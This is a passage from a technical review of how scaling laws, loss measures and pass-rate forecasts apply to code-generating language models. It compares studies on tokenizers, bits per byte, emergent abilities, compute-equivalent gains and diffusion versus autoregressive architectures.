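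Python has the smallest size exponent of the seven languages and the fifth-largest data exponent. These exponents don't support their other main conclusion, that interpreted languages, Python above all, have larger exponents than compiled ones and so gain more from scale.

Loss also depends on which programming languages are in the training data. Yang and colleagues trained some models on two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language, and others on one pass over the same tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. Adding C# lowered the loss on Java by about 20%, while most second languages raised the loss on Python by roughly 1% to 3%. Two models with the same N and D can therefore differ in loss by more than doubling N or D would explain.

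### Where the two studies agree

In Luo and colleagues' Chinchilla fit, doubling the data lowers the loss about twice as much as doubling the parameters in the middle of their range, at 1 billion parameters and 16 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that more data brings larger gains than more parameters in all seven languages.

Beyond this agreement, the fits differ on whether a much larger model should be trained on more or fewer tokens per parameter. Luo and colleagues' data exponent is smaller than their size exponent, so more data keeps reducing error slowly, and the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute. In the other seven fits, the data exponent is larger, so by the same algebra the best number would fall as compute grows. In the Python fit, the data term shrinks about 68-fold between 2 and 64 billion tokens, which leaves little error for further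 data to remove.

Neither study comes near the scale at which that advice would matter most. Luo and colleagues' three test runs used about 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP each, less than the 7.2 × 10²¹ used to train the largest Codex on code in 2021. The largest of the 420 single-language runs used about 1.2 × 10²¹. Yang and colleagues report also training larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters, but they note that leading code models exceed 100 billion parameters and train on several trillion tokens. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 300 times as much as each of Luo and colleagues' test runs.

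### Why loss per token can mislead

The Codex formula gives a loss of about 0.50 for a model with 12 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues measured 0.254 for one with 2.27 billion. These losses are not directly comparable because they come from different files and the two models split code into tokens differently.

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can differ a lot on code. Chen and colleagues added tokens for runs of spaces to the GPT-3 tokenizer, and the same code then took about 30% fewer tokens. Many of the removed tokens were presumably easy to predict, so removing them would raise the average loss per token even though the code was no harder to predict.

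Suppose one model splits a file into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 nats, and another splits it into 70 tokens with an average loss of 0.6 nats. The first model's total loss on the file is 50 nats and the second model's is 42. The second model has the higher loss per token but predicts the file better.

The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the file:

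bits per byte = (tokens × loss in nats) / (ln 2 × bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. If the file has 300 bytes, the first model scores about 0.24 bits per byte and the second about 0.20. Some researchers use bits per character instead, which equals bits per byte for plain English text and most code.

These bits have a concrete meaning. A method called arithmetic coding can use a model's predictions to store the file in almost exactly that many bits and recover it perfectly, so a model that predicts code well is also a good compressor of code. (The count leaves out the model itself, which would take up far more space than any one file.)

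Bits per byte corrects only for differences between tokenizers. Evaluators still have to test every model on the same files, keep those files out of every model's training data, and decide how much preceding text each model gets, since more context makes prediction easier.

### Does better compression go with better coding?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether compression could substitute for benchmark scores across model families. They took 31 public models from different developers and, for coding, measured bits per character on 98 million characters of recent GitHub code, mostly Python. They gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens and compared the results with scores on HumanEval, MBPP and the data-science benchmark DS-1000.

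Scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of around −0.95 (−1 would be a perfectly straight line). Mixtral (a mixture of experts) and Jamba (a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers) also fell near the line, so the relationship held for more than dense transformers.

The DeepSeek-Coder models scored consistently above the line. Huang and colleagues suspected that the models' training data included private data resembling HumanEval and MBPP, but could not reliably check this. A model far from the line may therefore be worth investigating for benchmark-specific training, though the gap could also reflect a skill that the compression test does not measure.

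In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried the same setup on several newer code models and found no clear correlation between compression and benchmark scores. They attributed this more to problems with the scores than to the compression measurements. Some models scored higher because they had seen instruction data during pretraining, while others scored lower because their answers were badly formatted. On one benchmark, for example, 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers were empty after the evaluators' software extracted the code.

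They therefore briefly trained each model further on up to 4,995 examples, mainly to teach it the expected format, and stopped once about 99% of its answers contained usable code. StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell to one. They also widened the tests to cover several languages, along with repairing, explaining and reasoning about code. A strong correlation returned, at −0.956, but it was now between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. Each equal drop in bits per character therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, which adds more points for a good model than for a poor one. The curve must level off before scores reach 100%.

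Xuyang and colleagues report an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic curve and 0.115 for a straight line. Taking logarithms changes the units of the error, so the comparison is less decisive than it looks. The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average, especially for code repair, and worse for the database language SQL than for Python. They say the fit isn't accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression. On this evidence, bits per character can be used to rank base models (those that have had only pretraining) roughly, but not to tell which of two similar ones writes better programs.

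The text used to measure loss also has to resemble the task for the loss to predict scores well. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared compression of GitHub code with scores on general-knowledge tests. Yang and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on programs paired with their translations into other languages. This lowered the loss on translation, and at 7 billion parameters it raised the pass rate on Java problems from 14.6% to 32.3% but lowered the rate on Python problems from 34.2% to 26.2%.

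### What later training does to the link

Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison because such models are "no longer general-purpose compressors". Fine-tuning on questions and answers trains a model to predict good answers, so it can become more useful to a programmer while getting worse at predicting an arbitrary GitHub file.

Reinforcement learning should weaken the link further, because a program that passes its tests earns the reward whether or not it resembles what a human would have written. None of these studies measured code loss before and after reinforcement learning.

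Suppose programmers write a certain function in two ways, equally often, and both work. A base model gives each version a probability of 0.45 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over programs that fail. Its pass@1 is 90%, and its average loss on the human-written versions is −ln 0.45, or about 0.8 nats for the whole function. Reinforcement learning then raises the first version's probability to 0.98 and lowers the second's to 0.01. Pass@1 rises to 99%, but the average loss rises to about 2.3 nats, because the model now gives a probability of only 0.01 to the version that programmers write half the time. An evaluator looking only at the loss would conclude that the model had become much worse at programming.

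## Can a large model's pass rate be predicted from small models?

Loss often falls smoothly enough to forecast, but a safety team needs to know how many of a model's programs will work. On some tests, models of several sizes all score close to zero, and then a larger one suddenly does well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They wrote that such an ability can't be predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores.

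### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose that only one program solves a task, that it is 100 tokens long, and that a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the rest. The chance of a fully correct program is that probability raised to the power of 100:

| Probability per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
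| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

With one try at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, a model at 0.90 would almost certainly solve none, a model at 0.95 would solve about one, and a model at 0.99 would solve about 60. In real programming, most tasks have many correct solutions and some tokens are much harder than others, but the same effect applies.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps arise in this way. If loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N, the probability of a correct token is

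p(N) = exp(−(c/N)^a)

where a and c are positive constants. The chance of getting all L tokens right is then roughly p(N)^L, which can shoot up, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p(N)), falls gradually.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of exactly correct answers jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The paper then rescored the same answers by how many tokens had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct them, and the improvement became gradual. Using more test problems showed that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right.

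Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two metrics. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. They also created a jump on purpose. They took a family of small image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size, counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and got a sudden "ability" to reconstruct images. They claimed only that some of the reported jumps are illusions.

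Unit tests are also all-or-nothing, because a nearly correct program can be useless. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected that a smoother metric does not explain the sudden rise in the metric evaluators care about. They agreed with the other part of the argument, that tests are often too coarse to detect small models' progress.

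A jump in the pass rate matters to users whatever its cause, and it may still be predictable if the probability of getting each token right follows a smooth curve. But a small error in forecasting that probability becomes a large error in the pass rate. For a 100-token program in which every token must be right, a forecast of 0.98 per token when the true value is 0.99 gives a predicted pass rate of 13% instead of 37%.

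### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a forecast of its HumanEval results, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

−mean(ln p) = a C^−b

where p is the pass rate on one problem, the mean is over problems, C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants.

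If a single problem follows this formula, its pass rate rises to its square root each time compute grows by the factor that halves the left-hand side. A pass rate of 1% rises to 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75%. All four steps lie on the same curve, although the first two could easily look like a sudden new ability.

The formula can't be used when a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and split the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

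Leaving out the hardest problems is a serious limitation, because a new capability is most likely to show up there. The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which does not determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two problems at 30% each, but the first pair averages 50% and the second 30%. Grouping problems by difficulty reduces this ambiguity, since pass rates within a group are more alike.

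OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company did not disclose the model's size, data or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat either forecast.

### Measuring pass rates close to zero

Hu, Liu and colleagues developed PassUntil, a method for measuring the very low pass rates of small models. The evaluator samples programs until r of them pass, where r is usually 1 or 2, and estimates the pass rate as r/K, where K is the total number of samples. With a limit of 100,000 samples per problem, this can detect a pass rate of 1 in 50,000. At that rate, a fixed 200 samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

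This estimator is biased, unlike the usual pass@k estimator. If the true pass rate is 1% and r is 1, the estimate averages about 4.7%, because a success on the first try gives an estimate of 100%. The bias may have inflated the reported pass rates, though not necessarily the errors in the forecasts.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. One series saw only code, and the other a mixture of code and general text. Starting from the power law for loss, they derived

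pass rate ≈ exp(−c N^−a)

which has the same shape as OpenAI's formula, with parameters in place of compute. They fitted it to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of the largest one. One version used a single curve for the whole test. The other used a separate curve for each problem, with help from the loss on reference answers where small models almost never succeeded.

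| Test and training data | Measured | Single curve | Curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05% relative error in the first row, which the abstract highlights, is the best of four results. The same method was off by 2.9% on HumanEval for the other series and by 19% on Emoji Movie (guessing a film from emojis), where the single curve did better. On HumanEval, the single curve was off by 9% and 21%.

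The forecasts also extrapolated over only a small increase in compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so going from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters takes only about 2.6 times the compute. OpenAI's forecast covered an increase of at least 1,000 times.

Some tasks did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, larger models improved faster than the formula allows. On the other three, some of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 samples, so the shape of the curve was unclear.

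Hu and colleagues suggested that the faster growth occurs because a model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and one that improves faster takes over as the model grows. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted the results better, but they described their check of this explanation as superficial. A need for several reasoning steps would not explain the faster growth. They proved that if each step follows the formula, progress on the whole task slows down relative to the formula, because the hardest step becomes the bottleneck.

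None of the eight tasks involves writing code, but if some coding skills behave the same way, forecasts from small models will be too low. For a safety team, that error is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high.

### How common are regular trends?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores follow a simple function of loss. A common approach is to transform the loss, for example by taking an exponential, and fit a straight line. This worked well for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, fell with scale, rose and then fell, were very noisy or showed no trend.

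Changing the data used to measure loss could also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed better, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

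They then compared ten tasks that appear in two separate studies and showed three whose trends differed between the studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, one study had no visible trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

This work uses code only as text for measuring loss. None of the 46 tasks requires a model to generate an answer, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. This probably matters because guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, and the noise around that figure can hide a small model's progress. A randomly guessed program almost never passes, so even a few successes are informative.

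### Predicting code scores from compute

Loss may not be needed as an intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly from training compute. They ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens, 15% of them code in the main mixture. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

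−ln Q = A / C^a

where Q is the score on a benchmark, and A and a are constants for that benchmark. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates, whereas this formula takes the logarithm of the average, so it predicts the ordinary score.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On HumanEval, the average error was 1.7 percentage points, or 5.1% of the score. On LBPP, a harder set of Python problems, it was 1.5 points, or 13.4% of the score, because scores there were low. A more flexible formula whose slope can change had a larger relative error on HumanEval (8.3%) and a smaller one on LBPP (6.7%). Over all twelve benchmarks, the two formulas had nearly equal relative errors, at 4.7% and 5.0%.

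In a separate comparison, predicting loss from compute and then scores from loss gave average errors of 6.4% to 6.7%, compared with 2.0% for the formula that predicts scores directly. An error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score and can grow.

They also extended the formula to repeated tries on HumanEval:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ (ln C)(ln k)

Here k is the number of tries, Q is pass@k, and α, β and δ are fitted constants. At any fixed compute, the formula reduces to the power law in k that Brown and colleagues used. The last term lets the effect of extra tries depend on training compute. In these experiments, models with more training compute gained more from extra tries by this measure, which differs slightly from Brown and colleagues' observation that curves within a family have much the same shape. When fitted to smaller runs with up to 32 tries,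 the formula had an average error of 2.8 points, or 7.9%, on held-out results.

These forecasts are good, but when fitting the formula for single tries, Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, since lower scores were too noisy. Their results therefore provide little evidence about when a model that solves almost nothing will begin to succeed. The training data matters too. When the team trained models on C4 alone, with no added code or mathematics, scores on code tests stayed at chance level.

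### How close must the small models be?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied this by backtesting, which means predicting a known result using only earlier ones. They used the eight Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and included checkpoints saved during training. They tried to predict the results of the largest model after 300 billion training tokens, or about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. They tested the models on 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and none were coding problems.

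They fitted

−ln(pass@k) = E + A / C^a

with separate constants for each k. They then set a limit on compute, fitted the formula only to checkpoints below it, and raised the limit step by step. On GSM8K, the forecasts for 1 and 100 tries became reliable once the fit included a checkpoint with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 tries, it had to have about a thirtieth.

Even then, the relative error in −ln(pass@k) levelled off at around 10% for 1 and 100 tries. For a true pass rate of 10%, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 8% or 13%.

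A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fitted the known results more closely, but was not much better at predicting the largest model's pass rate. A third formula used the probability a model assigns to reference solutions. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit used only models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, though its forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use it before training a model, a developer would also have to predict that probability.

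By this standard, OpenAI's forecast extrapolated unusually far, by a factor of 1,000. The forecast may have worked because OpenAI trained its smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, drew many samples and excluded the hardest problems. It is also a single success, which OpenAI itself reported.

The Pythia results show that a formula fitted to one model family can fail badly on another. For one try at GSM8K, the constant E was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e^−2, or 14%. Krajewski and colleagues' errors on the same benchmark (5.6 points, or 9.7%) imply that their largest models scored somewhere near 58%. The prompts and sampling differed, but their training data, which included 10% mathematics, probably explains much of the gap. The 14% limit therefore seems specific to Pythia and its training.

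In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on arithmetic, common sense and translation. The formula predicted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's scores to within about three points on all three tasks, but its common-sense forecast for Gemma-2-2B, a model from another family, was 26 points too low.

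### Replacing the formula with a neural network

If tasks follow many different curves, a program might learn their shapes from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. These probabilities contain information that average loss discards, since two models with the same average loss can be good at different things.

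Hu, Pan and colleagues trained the network on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. In the tests, they gave it the first 20% of a new run, and it predicted the rest. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve based on average loss. The S-curve had the advantage of using the true future loss, which the network was not given.

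The network also handled unfamiliar models better than the S-curve did, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers. The S-curve's errors on these models were around four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The network correctly predicted which of two training configurations would end up with the better score 76.6% of the time.

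Unlike OpenAI's forecast, this one requires a developer to complete a fifth of the large run first. That may be soon enough to stop a disappointing run, but it is late for planning safeguards. Hu, Pan and colleagues name only question-answering benchmarks, so it is unclear how well the method would work on code.

### Do the results conflict?

Only three groups tested forecasts of code pass rates: OpenAI; Hu, Liu and colleagues; and Krajewski and colleagues. All three report mostly good results. Lourie and colleagues report the most negative findings, but for other kinds of task.

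The disagreement is partly about what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after transforming the loss, and classed a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula that is itself S-shaped, and applied it after scores had begun to rise. The same curve could therefore be irregular by the first standard and still fit the formula. Both groups agree that results depend on the data and the training set-up.

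Pass rates on a coding task that nobody has studied may not follow a regular curve. The successful code forecasts come from short Python problems, mostly HumanEval. They don't show that anyone could predict how well a model will repair a large software project, which may require hundreds of steps and a good scaffold.

### When reinforcement learning follows

Krajewski and colleagues forecast how models score on code right after pretraining, but developers now usually train code models further. The team notes that instruction tuning and preference training can change scores, so its formulas may need extra terms.

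Ignoring later training may have been less of a problem for GPT-4. On multiple-choice exams, OpenAI found that the pretrained model and the version trained with human feedback did equally well on average. Human feedback taught the model which answers people preferred. Reinforcement learning on unit tests rewards working programs, so it could raise the pass rate much more directly.

A developer could try to extend the forecasts by running the same reinforcement learning on several small models and fitting a curve to the results. But the amount of reinforcement learning, the choice of problems and the limit on answer length would all affect the curve. A large model might also learn from problems that small models never solve. Small models earn no reward on those problems, so their results would give little indication of this extra learning.

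Forecasts of pass@k after pretraining might still give a rough idea of what reinforcement learning could achieve. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it can already produce. If so, the share of problems the pretrained model solves at least once in many tries is an upper limit on the share it can solve in one try after reinforcement learning. But AceReason-Nemotron kept its lead over its starting model on a programming benchmark even when both had many tries, so that limit may be too low for code.

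## How can two architectures be compared on one scale?

A formula fitted to one model family often fails on another, so two architectures rarely share a single curve. Evaluators can still compare them by finding out how much training compute each needs to reach the same result. The ratio is the compute-equivalent gain, and it takes three steps to find:

1. Choose a target, such as a loss of 0.3 on a fixed set of Python files.
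2. For each method, find the smallest amount of training compute that reaches the target. This usually means training several sizes of model at several budgets and keeping the best size at each budget.
3. Divide the older method's compute by the newer method's.

If the older method needs 8 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same performance as the newer one does with 2 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. A method can be an architecture, an optimiser or a whole training recipe. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure to estimate the transformer's gain over recurrent networks and the other designs in its data. The median estimate is 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

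Effective compute is the compute used in training, multiplied by such gains. A model trained by the newer method with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10²² FLOP, because the older method would need that much to match it. This is correct only if the gain of 4, which came from a smaller budget, still holds at the larger one.

### Why the gain can change with scale

Suppose an old method has a reducible loss (the part above the irreducible floor) of C^−0.05, and a new method has C^−0.06, with compute C in arbitrary units. The old method matches a new model trained with compute C when

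C_old^−0.05 = C^−0.06

which gives C_old = C^1.2. The gain is therefore C^1.2 / C, or C^0.2. That is about 4 when C is 10³ and about 16 when C is 10⁶. An evaluator who measured the gain at 10³ and assumed it was constant would underestimate the new method's effective compute fourfold at 10⁶.

Here C is the new method's compute. Some papers express the gain in terms of the old method's compute, which gives C_old^(1/6) for the same two curves. Both conventions describe the same pairs of models, but they give different gains at a compute of 10⁶.

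If the exponents are equal and only the constants differ, the gain is the same at every scale. For reducible losses of A/C^a and B/C^a, it is

gain = (A/B)^(1/a)

With a = 0.06, an architecture whose reducible loss is 10% higher than another's needs about 4.9 times as much compute to match it. A 1% error in measuring the reducible loss changes the gain by about 18%.

### The LSTM and the transformer

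In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether real architectures behave like these invented curves. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before the transformer appeared in 2017. They trained both on C4 web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million, which is tiny by current standards.

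After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 C^−0.067

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. With these exponents, the gain grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

The figure of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the fitted curve reaches the lower loss only at about 8 × 10¹⁷. The LSTM might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

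Most later changes to the transformer gave a nearly constant gain as compute increased. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of them at once (the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule), the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. That difference would make the gain grow by about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. Switching the optimiser between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent also made little difference to the exponent.

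The separate gains, measured on a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, were modest:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying separate gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues expected a gain of 3.55 from the four changes together, based on the individual estimates, but they measured 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. An estimate of effective compute that multiplies gains from separate experiments could be far too high.

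### What this does to earlier estimates

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about a 76-fold gain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, even after adding other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and got a total factor of 3,360. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer contributed a factor of 352, and splitting compute better between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

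The gain from the second change also depends on scale, though the exponents do not differ. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended increasing parameters much faster than data, with N growing as C^0.73. If the later Chinchilla law is correct, that split was nearly optimal at moderate budgets and increasingly wasteful at larger ones. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from correcting it is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.4 at 10²².

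The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, tens of thousands of times the compute of the study's largest run. Changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000. The study is therefore better evidence that the gain grows with scale than of how large it is now.

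The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. Their gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over dense transformers stays at about 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats such effects as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress.

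All the losses in this study are for web text. The LSTM's disadvantage could be larger or smaller on code, and it can't be calculated from these curves.

### Diffusion models and the choice of score

Diffusion models are a more current rival to left-to-right, or autoregressive, models. A widely cited estimate held that they need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked this estimate by training about 1,700 models on text at five compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

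The two kinds of model are hard to compare partly because they don't have the same natural score. An autoregressive model's loss is calculated directly from the probabilities of successive tokens. A diffusion model can fill in tokens in many orders, so researchers usually average its error over random orders. That average is only an upper bound on the loss, and in practice the model never generates in a random order. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the exact loss for the order the model would use when generating, which starts with the token it is most confident about.

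They also tested models that generate in blocks, from left to right, and use diffusion only within each block. Some of these had a separate encoder to read the finished text and a decoder to fill in the next block. The table gives the multiple of an autoregressive model's compute that each design needed at 10²⁰ FLOP:

| Diffusion model | By the usual bound | By exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence at once | 17.8 | 12.8 |
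| Blocks of 32 tokens | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, encoder and decoder | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, encoder and decoder | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, encoder and decoder | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The two figures in each row describe the same trained models. The smaller multiples lower in the table are partly expected, since a diffusion model with shorter blocks is closer to an autoregressive one.

The choice of score also affects whether the gap seems to close with scale. Measured by the usual bound, the whole-sequence model's loss falls with an exponent of 0.0623, almost the same as the autoregressive model's 0.0618, so the multiple hardly changes. Measured by exact loss, the whole-sequence model's exponent is 0.0659, and the fitted curves imply that the multiple shrinks by about 14% with each tenfold increase in compute. These curves have no irreducible loss term, so they are unreliable for predictions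 far beyond 10²⁰ FLOP. At 3 × 10²⁰, the one larger budget Wang and colleagues tested, the encoder-decoder models were still behind.

### Diffusion models trained on code

A matched comparison on code gives the opposite ranking, but under unusual conditions. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model on the same 10 billion tokens of code, nearly all Python. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters, used the same training settings, and went through the data about 150 times.

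The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on MBPP, but only near the end on HumanEval. Ni and colleagues suspect the prompts caused the difference, since the MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none. Halfway through training, the diffusion model would have scored higher on MBPP but lower on HumanEval.

Ni and colleagues trained only one model size on code, so the result can't show how the gap changes as models grow. On text, they trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger diffusion models overtook the autoregressive models sooner. The autoregressive models did better when there was plenty of fresh text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports a similar result, also on text, in which the compute needed for diffusion models to overtake autoregressive ones grows as a power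 law in the number of unique tokens.

The cause may be the training method rather than the architecture. Diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, so a repeated example is never quite the same. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding tokens. In its experiments, autoregressive models did as well or better once they had dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small. Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout, which helped but did not close the gap.

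Repeated data can also leave the compute-equivalent gain undefined. If an autoregressive model stops improving after a few passes, it cannot reach some target that the diffusion model reaches, however long it trains on the same data. The ratio then has no finite value, even though the autoregressive model needs less compute for every easier target.

Fan, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-DiffCoder*, made a comparison closer to how developers build code models. They took a partly trained version of Seed-Coder, an autoregressive model with 8 billion parameters, and continued its training by diffusion in blocks of four tokens, on 1.3 trillion tokens drawn from Seed-Coder's own data. Before instruction tuning, the two models scored as follows:

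| Test | Seed-Coder | Stable-DiffCoder |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 77.4 | 79.3 |
| MBPP | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| MBPP+ (the same tasks with more tests) | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| MultiPL-E, average of eight languages | 67.6 | 71.2 |
| MultiPL-E, C# only | 53.8 | 70.3 |
| MultiPL-E, JavaScript only | 77.6 | 73.1 |

The HumanEval gain is about three problems out of 164, which is well within the noise. The C# gain is much larger, and Fan and colleagues suggest that diffusion helps most with languages that are rare in the training data. After instruction tuning, Stable-DiffCoder led by 6.2 points on MHPP, a set of harder Python problems, and trailed by 1.2 points on LiveCodeBench.

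These results support finishing an autoregressive model with diffusion training. They don't show how much compute a diffusion model would need from scratch, because much of Stable-DiffCoder's ability came from Seed-Coder. Equal numbers of training tokens may not mean equal compute either, since Wang and colleagues estimate that a training step for an ordinary block-diffusion model takes about twice as much compute as an autoregressive step. Fan and colleagues made the final comparison at only one size. They also trained 2.5-billion-parameter models, but used those to choose the order of training stages.

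### Recurrent layers and code

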